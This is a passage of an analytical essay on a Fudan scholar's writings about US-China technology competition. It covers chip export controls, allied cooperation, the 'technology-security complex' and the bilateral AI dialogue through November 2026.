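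Companies adapted to the rules. Nvidia designed a less powerful processor, the A800, that it could still sell to Chinese customers. American officials worried that China would combine weaker chips or rent computing power through cloud services, and in the summer of 2023 they were considering tighter rules on both. The controls thus led to pressure for more controls, which is a reason to doubt that the "small yard" of restricted technologies would stay small.

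Washington was restricting investment too. Zhao cited an estimate that Chinese investors accounted for 4 per cent of foreign acquisitions in the United States but 15 per cent of the cases reviewed by its foreign investment committee. The Biden administration also wanted to limit American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI.

### External balancing: the "chip alliance"

The "chip alliance" Zhao described was several separate arrangements. He thought the most important was Chip 4, which brought together the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington wanted its members to coordinate export controls and investment screening, protect trade secrets, and share information about stocks, demand and deliveries to give early warning of supply problems. It coordinated with the European Union through a separate council, and offered countries such as Malaysia and India a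 larger role in assembling and testing chips.

Each partner had something the United States lacked. Taiwan and South Korea could manufacture advanced chips, Japan supplied special materials and equipment, and the Dutch company ASML made essential lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Zhao's manufacturing figures are hard to reconcile. He attributed 92 per cent of world output below 10 nanometres to Taiwan and 37 per cent of world capacity at 10 nanometres or below to South Korean companies (smaller numbers generally indicate more advanced chips). These shares add up to 129 per cent, and the two measures differ too slightly to explain the excess.

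Much of Zhao's account of the alliance describes what Washington hoped to achieve. The new Japanese and Dutch rules are stronger evidence of actual cooperation. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of chip equipment and products. Zhao thought they might even affect China's production of less advanced chips. The Dutch rules, published in June 2023, were narrower and mainly covered some lithography systems and the most advanced equipment for depositing thin films of material on chips.

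### The limits Zhao saw

Zhao expected the American policy to run into trouble at home. Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, estimated that making chips in the United States would cost 50 per cent more than in Taiwan, and the American industry would need 300,000 skilled workers by 2030. Senator Bernie Sanders and other critics called the subsidies corporate welfare, because companies had already planned to expand in the United States. Zhao also expected members of Congress to fight over which places would receive the money.

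American chipmakers had an even more direct reason to object, since they made much of their money in China. Zhao cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would reduce American companies' world market share by 18 percentage points and their revenue by 37 per cent. They would then have less to spend on research. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that China accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of the relevant sales and warned that American companies could permanently lose the chance to compete there.

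These companies had an interest in making the controls sound harmful, so their forecasts are not neutral evidence. The estimate also assumed a complete ban, but Washington was still allowing many sales. Still, the companies' resistance adds to the second part of geotechnology by showing that a technology company can increase a government's power and still oppose that government when national security policy makes it lose customers.

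The same conflict appeared among the allies. Chinese customers supplied about 15 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2021, and its chief executive warned that excessive controls would worsen chip shortages. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said Washington could not expect the Netherlands simply to copy American rules. Washington gave Samsung and TSMC one-year exemptions for their operations in China and was planning to extend them. France, Germany and South Korea introduced their own subsidies, partly to stop companies from moving to the United States. The chip alliance was therefore too loose to call a bloc, although the Dutch government eventually tightened its controls.

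Zhao also doubted that restrictions could do more than slow China down. He cited the research firm TechInsights, which found that SMIC had delivered 7-nanometre chips, two generations beyond its earlier 14-nanometre technology. Chinese companies were also looking for ways to train advanced AI with fewer or weaker chips. The SMIC finding dates from August 2022, before the October controls, so it is evidence against the earlier restrictions but of little use in judging the later ones.

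He advised China to prepare for more pressure and develop its own chip industry, but also to keep taking part in international research and use its large market to loosen the alliance. This advice depends on the divisions he had described, because China would have had little to gain from courting American companies and allies if they had fully shared Washington's aims.

### A Cold War in technology only?

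In February 2024 Zhao (2024) presented geotechnology to English-speaking readers in *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens*. He cited Robert Atkinson, the president of an American technology think tank, and others who had observed that the United States and the Soviet Union fought the Cold War mainly with military strength, while the new competition between China and the United States was at its core about economic strength based on technological leadership. Zhao had drawn a similar contrast in 2019, with geo-economic competition replacing military force, but he now treated technological leadership as the basis of economic power.

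This contrast is compatible with his talk of a "tech Cold War" if that phrase describes a set of American policies and the contrast describes the whole relationship. In the chip article, Zhao used the phrase for things Washington did to China, such as blacklisting companies and blocking equipment, not for a struggle that both governments were waging.

In *U.S. Seeks to Divide and Conquer Global South*, Zhao (2024) argued in August that Washington was trying to draw developing countries away from China. He mentioned a "new cold war" in his conclusion, but attributed the idea to James Traub of New York University, who said that these countries did not want to choose sides in one and preferred a "new non-aligned movement". Zhao's own term for American policy was "strategic competition", which he also used in Zhao (2023), *The US Strategy to Maintain Hegemony and the Future of China-US Relations*,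 an article about American efforts to renew the country's material, network and ideological power. He did not call the whole relationship a new Cold War in any of these discussions.

Even so, his theory makes it difficult to keep the Cold War confined to technology. "Cross-domain competition" means that disputes over chips also involve military security, ideology and alliances, which helped make the original Cold War more than a trade embargo. Zhao did not explain how far the competition could spread into these areas before a label limited to technology became inaccurate.

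Liu Shengxiang and Li Yunpeng (2023), scholars at Shanghai International Studies University, called American policy "Cold War brinkmanship" (*lengzhan bianyuan zhengce*). In ordinary brinkmanship, a government threatens war to force concessions without wanting to fight. Liu and Li argued that Washington was using the prospect of a cold war in the same way. They placed this policy between a real cold war and a mixture of competition and cooperation.

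Its main instruments were unilateral sanctions, extreme pressure and, above all, high-tech decoupling. A real cold war would add a broad economic blockade, diplomatic isolation, nuclear threats and confrontation between military alliances. Liu and Li thought Trump had briefly crossed into a real cold war in 2020, the year he suggested the United States could cut off the whole relationship. Biden went back to more selective pressure and relied more on allies, but Liu and Li saw this as a continuation of the same policy.

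Liu and Li argued that Washington stopped short of a full cold war because of the cost, economic interdependence, China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and American allies' own interests in China. But they warned that a reckless leader or an unexpected crisis could turn brinkmanship into a cold war.

Liu and Li's concept of brinkmanship explains why American policy could become harsher and then softer without changing its basic aim. It is also difficult to disprove, because it covers both harsh and conciliatory periods, including moments when Washington crossed the brink and came back. Zhao's label is narrower and easier to check against particular export rules. But all three agree on the main point, that the United States had made technology the centre of its pressure on China without starting a cold war across the whole relationship. Zhao's chip article is mostly about the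 damage to China's industry and the limits of American power, while Liu and Li worry more that the pressure could push the two countries into the wider conflict that both governments said they wanted to avoid.

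## The technology-security complex and AI in Trump's second term

After his 2023 article on chips, Zhao wrote about the companies and investors that wanted a harder line on China. He called their ties to American security agencies the "technology-security complex" and called the people who wanted to cut China off "technology hawks." He introduced both terms around the end of Biden's presidency and used them to explain why he expected more pressure under Donald Trump.

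### Who belongs to the complex

The technology-security complex is a network of US security agencies, technology firms, investors, industry associations and think tanks. Zhao wrote in his 2024 article on the subject that the private members help the agencies with defence innovation, intelligence analysis and strategic advice. The Pentagon brings commercial technology into the armed forces through its Defense Innovation Unit, and the CIA has a centre for working with technology companies.

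The US military pays technology companies, and technology investors fund political campaigns. The Army, Air Force and Space Force work with the data-analysis company Palantir. In *Dealing with the New Technology-Security Complex*, Zhao (2025) listed Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen among Trump's donors and noted that Thiel had helped JD Vance win his Senate seat. In *Silicon soldiers of fortune* (2025), published in China Daily, he added that such people profited from talk of conflict with China. Zhao gave no figures for contracts or donations, so it is hard to tell how much these interests influence policy.

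Officials and executives also move between government and outside organisations. Jason Matheny held technology and security posts in Biden's White House before he became head of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman, sat on the board of OpenAI, and Paul Nakasone, a retired director of the National Security Agency, joined it in June 2024. Zhao described both men as tough on China. Their careers show close ties between government and the AI industry, but Zhao did not identify a decision that either man changed.

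Think tanks such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology provide advice, as does the Hill and Valley Forum, where members of Congress meet technology executives and investors. The forum's founder, Jacob Helberg, called it "a coalition to win the second cold war with China", and Trump later chose him for a senior economic post at the State Department. Zhao quoted the phrase to show how hawks think and did not adopt it.

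In *Technology Hawks, National Security and the U.S. Strategic Competition against China* (2025), Zhao defined technology hawks as members of the business, political and academic elites who believe the United States must defend its technological lead, speed up decoupling and curb China's technological development. He saw them as a third group alongside the "economic hawks" and "ideological hawks" who had long influenced China policy. One of his examples was Senator Mark Warner, a former technology entrepreneur who described national security as a technology race with China.

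However, the companies do not all want the same policy. Anduril, a defence contractor, can gain from military tension with China, but Nvidia loses customers. Zhao mentioned Nvidia's close contact with the National Security Council, but the council was asking Nvidia to comply with export controls that the company had criticised. The idea of a technology-security complex therefore fits Anduril and Palantir much better than Nvidia.

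### The comparison with the military-industrial complex

Zhao called the technology-security complex a "new variant" of the military-industrial complex, the close relationship between the armed forces and the arms industry that President Dwight Eisenhower warned in 1961 could gain too much influence. During the Cold War, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics received most of the benefit from military spending against a Soviet threat. Zhao thought Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX were gaining a similar role in the competition with China.

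Yet Zhao also called the new complex "truly a different entity", without explaining how it differs. His examples suggest it is broader. The older contractors mainly built weapons for the government, whereas the newer network includes venture capitalists, diplomats and companies with large civilian businesses. It also reaches into universities. According to Zhao, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, now works with the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Council to review projects and limit cooperation with China.

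In 2026 he returned to the older term in the title of *Geopolitical Rivalry, Technological Competition, and the Renewal of U.S. Military-Industrial Complex*. "Renewal" implies more continuity than "a different entity."

Unlike a list of blocs and proxy wars, the comparison brings commercial motives into the Cold War question. Companies that profit from a rivalry have a reason to keep it going, even if the original danger declines. Zhao therefore described the complex as both a result of American competition with China and a cause of further security restrictions. But he provided much better evidence that the complex exists than that it drives policy. He also discussed only the American side, although China has its own policy of "military-civil fusion", which links civilian companies to the modernisation of its armed forces.

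### Would the pressure grow under Trump?

Zhao wrote that the pressure "may be further strengthened", and he had two main reasons for expecting this. Both American parties supported technological competition with China, and many technology investors who had backed Trump would now have access to the White House.

Zhu Feng, one of the optimists in Zhao's 2019 survey, and Ling Banghao agreed in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0", 2025) that technology was the core of American policy. They expected new laws, new government offices and a bipartisan consensus to keep the policy in place for some time, but argued that Washington could not maintain it indefinitely, let alone carry on a new Cold War.

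Their reasons were practical. American allies wanted to trade with China and did not want to become pawns. Nvidia designed another chip for Chinese customers after Washington tightened its export controls in 2023. Research funding for Washington's own plans under the CHIPS and Science Act was also about $7 billion short.

Zhu and Ling divided Trump's team into technology elites, anti-China hawks and pragmatists, and expected them to disagree. Zhao's "technology hawks" combine much of the first two groups. If Zhu and Ling are right, Trump's friends in Silicon Valley could moderate his China policy as well as harden it. But their forecast is weakened by the fact that governments can continue expensive and unsuccessful policies for many years, and Zhu and Ling themselves cited scholars who expected a strategic stalemate of up to thirty years.

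Cai Cuihong, a colleague of Zhao's at Fudan, and Wang Biye, a graduate student there, thought American policy was becoming warlike. In a 2025 article on the "war-ization" (*zhanzhenghua*) of technological competition, Cai and Wang applied four strategies from the study of war:

- Attrition wears down an opponent's resources. Their examples were limits on investment and on exchanges of students and researchers.
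- Punishment inflicts pain to weaken an opponent's will. Washington did this by closing its market to Chinese companies. Huawei's revenue in the Americas fell from about 52 billion yuan in 2019 to 35 billion in 2023.
- Denial removes the means to fight. In technology, this means export controls on advanced chips and equipment.
- Risk threatens an escalation that neither side can fully control. Cai and Wang used this category for technology alliances that could isolate China.

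"Denial" describes the chip controls well, but "risk" is a poor label for forming an alliance, which does not in itself threaten uncontrolled escalation. The war vocabulary can also make ordinary industrial policy look more aggressive than it is, since Cai and Wang treated research funding and technical education as the "defensive" side of the same campaign. They did acknowledge that China's military-civil fusion had alarmed Washington.

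Cai and Wang expected Trump to intensify all four strategies, but warned that a war that goes against a country's own long-term interests could exhaust that country. American companies might lose markets while China learned to do without those companies. Cai and Wang expected a harsher policy than Zhu and Ling did, but their view of the damage it could do was similar.

In November 2026, Washington tightened Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. But China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. Zhao was right that the pressure would continue, but a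 government that fully accepted the technology hawks' programme would probably not have licensed the H200.

### Low-cost hegemony and managed cooperation

The White House published the National Security Strategy for Trump's second term in December 2025. In *Low-Cost Hegemony*, Zhao (2026) thought the strategy moved the emphasis from competition abroad to restructuring the United States and the Western world. In his reading, Trump still wanted global dominance but was trying to maintain it with fewer resources, by being more selective about US commitments and expecting more in return from allies.

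Zhao found the language on China more measured than in Biden's strategy or the one Trump published in 2017, but he did not take this as a sign of reconciliation. The administration still saw China as the most significant competitor, and he expected stronger economic and technological competition, more military deterrence in the Indo-Pacific, and pressure on Chinese influence in Latin America and elsewhere.

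Zhao described the emerging relationship as a long-term rivalry in which each country would try to limit the other's power but would still deal with the other where it suited both. From this he derived "managed cooperation", meaning limited cooperation within this rivalry. It resembles the "competitive co-existence" he proposed in 2019, but relies less on the hope that trade and investment will hold the relationship together. He also advised China to increase its own capabilities and improve its policy tools towards the United States, as well as cooperating.

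Relations in 2026 broadly fit this description. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the first two meetings had produced a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the United States wanted to "de-risk", not decouple.

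This arrangement may depend heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which offers little assurance about relations under their successors. Zhao's idea of *managed* cooperation would be more convincing if officials and institutions could keep it going after a change of president.

### Narrower scientific ties

Zhao applied a similar approach to science in a July 2026 paper with Chen Yutong, a graduate student at his institute. According to Fan Chen of the South China Morning Post, they argued that scientific ties could stabilise US–China relations if the two governments stayed in continuous contact, accepted narrower areas of collaboration and drew clear boundaries between security and development.

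Scientific and academic ties between the two countries had suffered badly. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in 2018 to combat suspected trade-secret theft, contributed to a large outflow of US-trained Chinese scientists. The number of American students in China fell from about 11,000 in 2019 to under 2,000, most of them on short undergraduate programmes. But the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, as Cai and Wang noted, so they still have a formal basis for cooperation.

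Clear boundaries could protect researchers from arbitrary suspicion, because they would know in advance which projects were acceptable. But American security agencies would almost certainly demand a say in setting those boundaries, and Zhao had criticised their involvement in reviewing basic research. Narrower cooperation also does harm that is difficult to measure, since scientists cannot always predict which exchanges will lead to useful discoveries.

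### Zhao's proposals on artificial intelligence

In 2019 Zhao mentioned AI only once. Chinese and American officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and a month later Zhao discussed it at length in the Chinese edition of the Global Times. He called the talks an important attempt to find a constructive way to deal with emerging technologies, but he thought American pressure was still increasing.

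Most of the article is about American military AI. Zhao described Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose results the US military had used to identify targets in Yemen, Iraq and Syria. Its developers included Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft. He also mentioned plans for more than 1,000 AI-controlled combat aircraft by 2028, each costing between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35 fighter. He called the Pentagon the driver of an AI arms race and wanted the major powers to agree on limits. He did not discuss China's own military use of AI, so the article is little help in judging whether China is also driving the race.

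His remarks at the Shanghai Forum, which Fudan posted in spring 2026, were more balanced and contained more specific proposals. In *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, Zhao (2026) called AI a central arena of strategic competition, with effects on critical minerals, energy and industry. He thought American policy had moved from controlling risks to accelerating innovation, while China put more emphasis on practical uses in manufacturing, robotics and open-source models. Some of the text probably came from older material, because it refers to a "potential" second Trump administration when that administration had already been in office for over a year.

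Zhao proposed sorting AI activity into basic research, commercial applications and sensitive military uses. The US and Chinese governments would then proceed gradually and in separate "modules", so that a dispute over one subject would not have to stop work on the others. He recommended that they resume official consultations and discuss biosecurity and the role of AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order and direct the use of nuclear weapons. He also suggested that they jointly provide AI-related public goods to developing countries.

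Nuclear command was a sensible place to start. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither government would benefit from an accidental launch.

### Can the three categories be separated?

Zhao's categories describe what people do with AI, so they are difficult to apply to export controls, which usually cover the chips or models themselves. A data centre can use the same chips to train a translation system and a system for choosing military targets. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Zhao's examples, worked on Project Maven while selling cloud services to ordinary businesses.

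Washington therefore has a reason to restrict a chip even when a Chinese buyer really wants it for commercial purposes. A licence can forbid military use, but American officials would struggle to check what happens inside a Chinese data centre. Cai and Wang saw such restrictions as a way of extending military controls to civilian technology. They have a point, and the overlap between civilian and military uses had also left the size of Biden's "small yard" unsettled.

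Zhao's categories are a poor guide to which chips to sell, but they are a reasonable way to organise talks about rules of conduct. A government can promise to keep a human in charge of a nuclear launch whether its software came from a university, a company or a military laboratory. Verification would still be hard, but both sides could understand what they had promised.

Biosecurity belongs to all three categories. A model that helps a researcher develop a vaccine might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, whether or not that person works for a government. Safety testing before release raises the same problem, because developers don't yet know everything users will do with a general-purpose model when they test it.

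### Have the governments resumed AI talks?

China and the United States resumed talks on AI in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called this their first dialogue on AI, evidently meaning the first in a new series, because officials from the two countries had met on the subject in Geneva two years earlier.

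During the visit, the governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text used the name "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese government said "in November".

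Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, set out what Beijing might want from that meeting in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). It proposed common definitions of serious risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

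The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are less clear. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported only that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI safety and AI to remain under human control. It did not mention a military agreement, so Bessent's account is weak evidence that China had accepted a specific commitment.

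Neither account mentions a separate November round of the AI dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it, or officials may have met without announcing it. The government talks Zhao proposed have resumed, but there is no evidence that his advice played a part, and the announcements of the dialogue do not mention biosecurity or nuclear command. As far as is publicly known, the incident channel is also unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.
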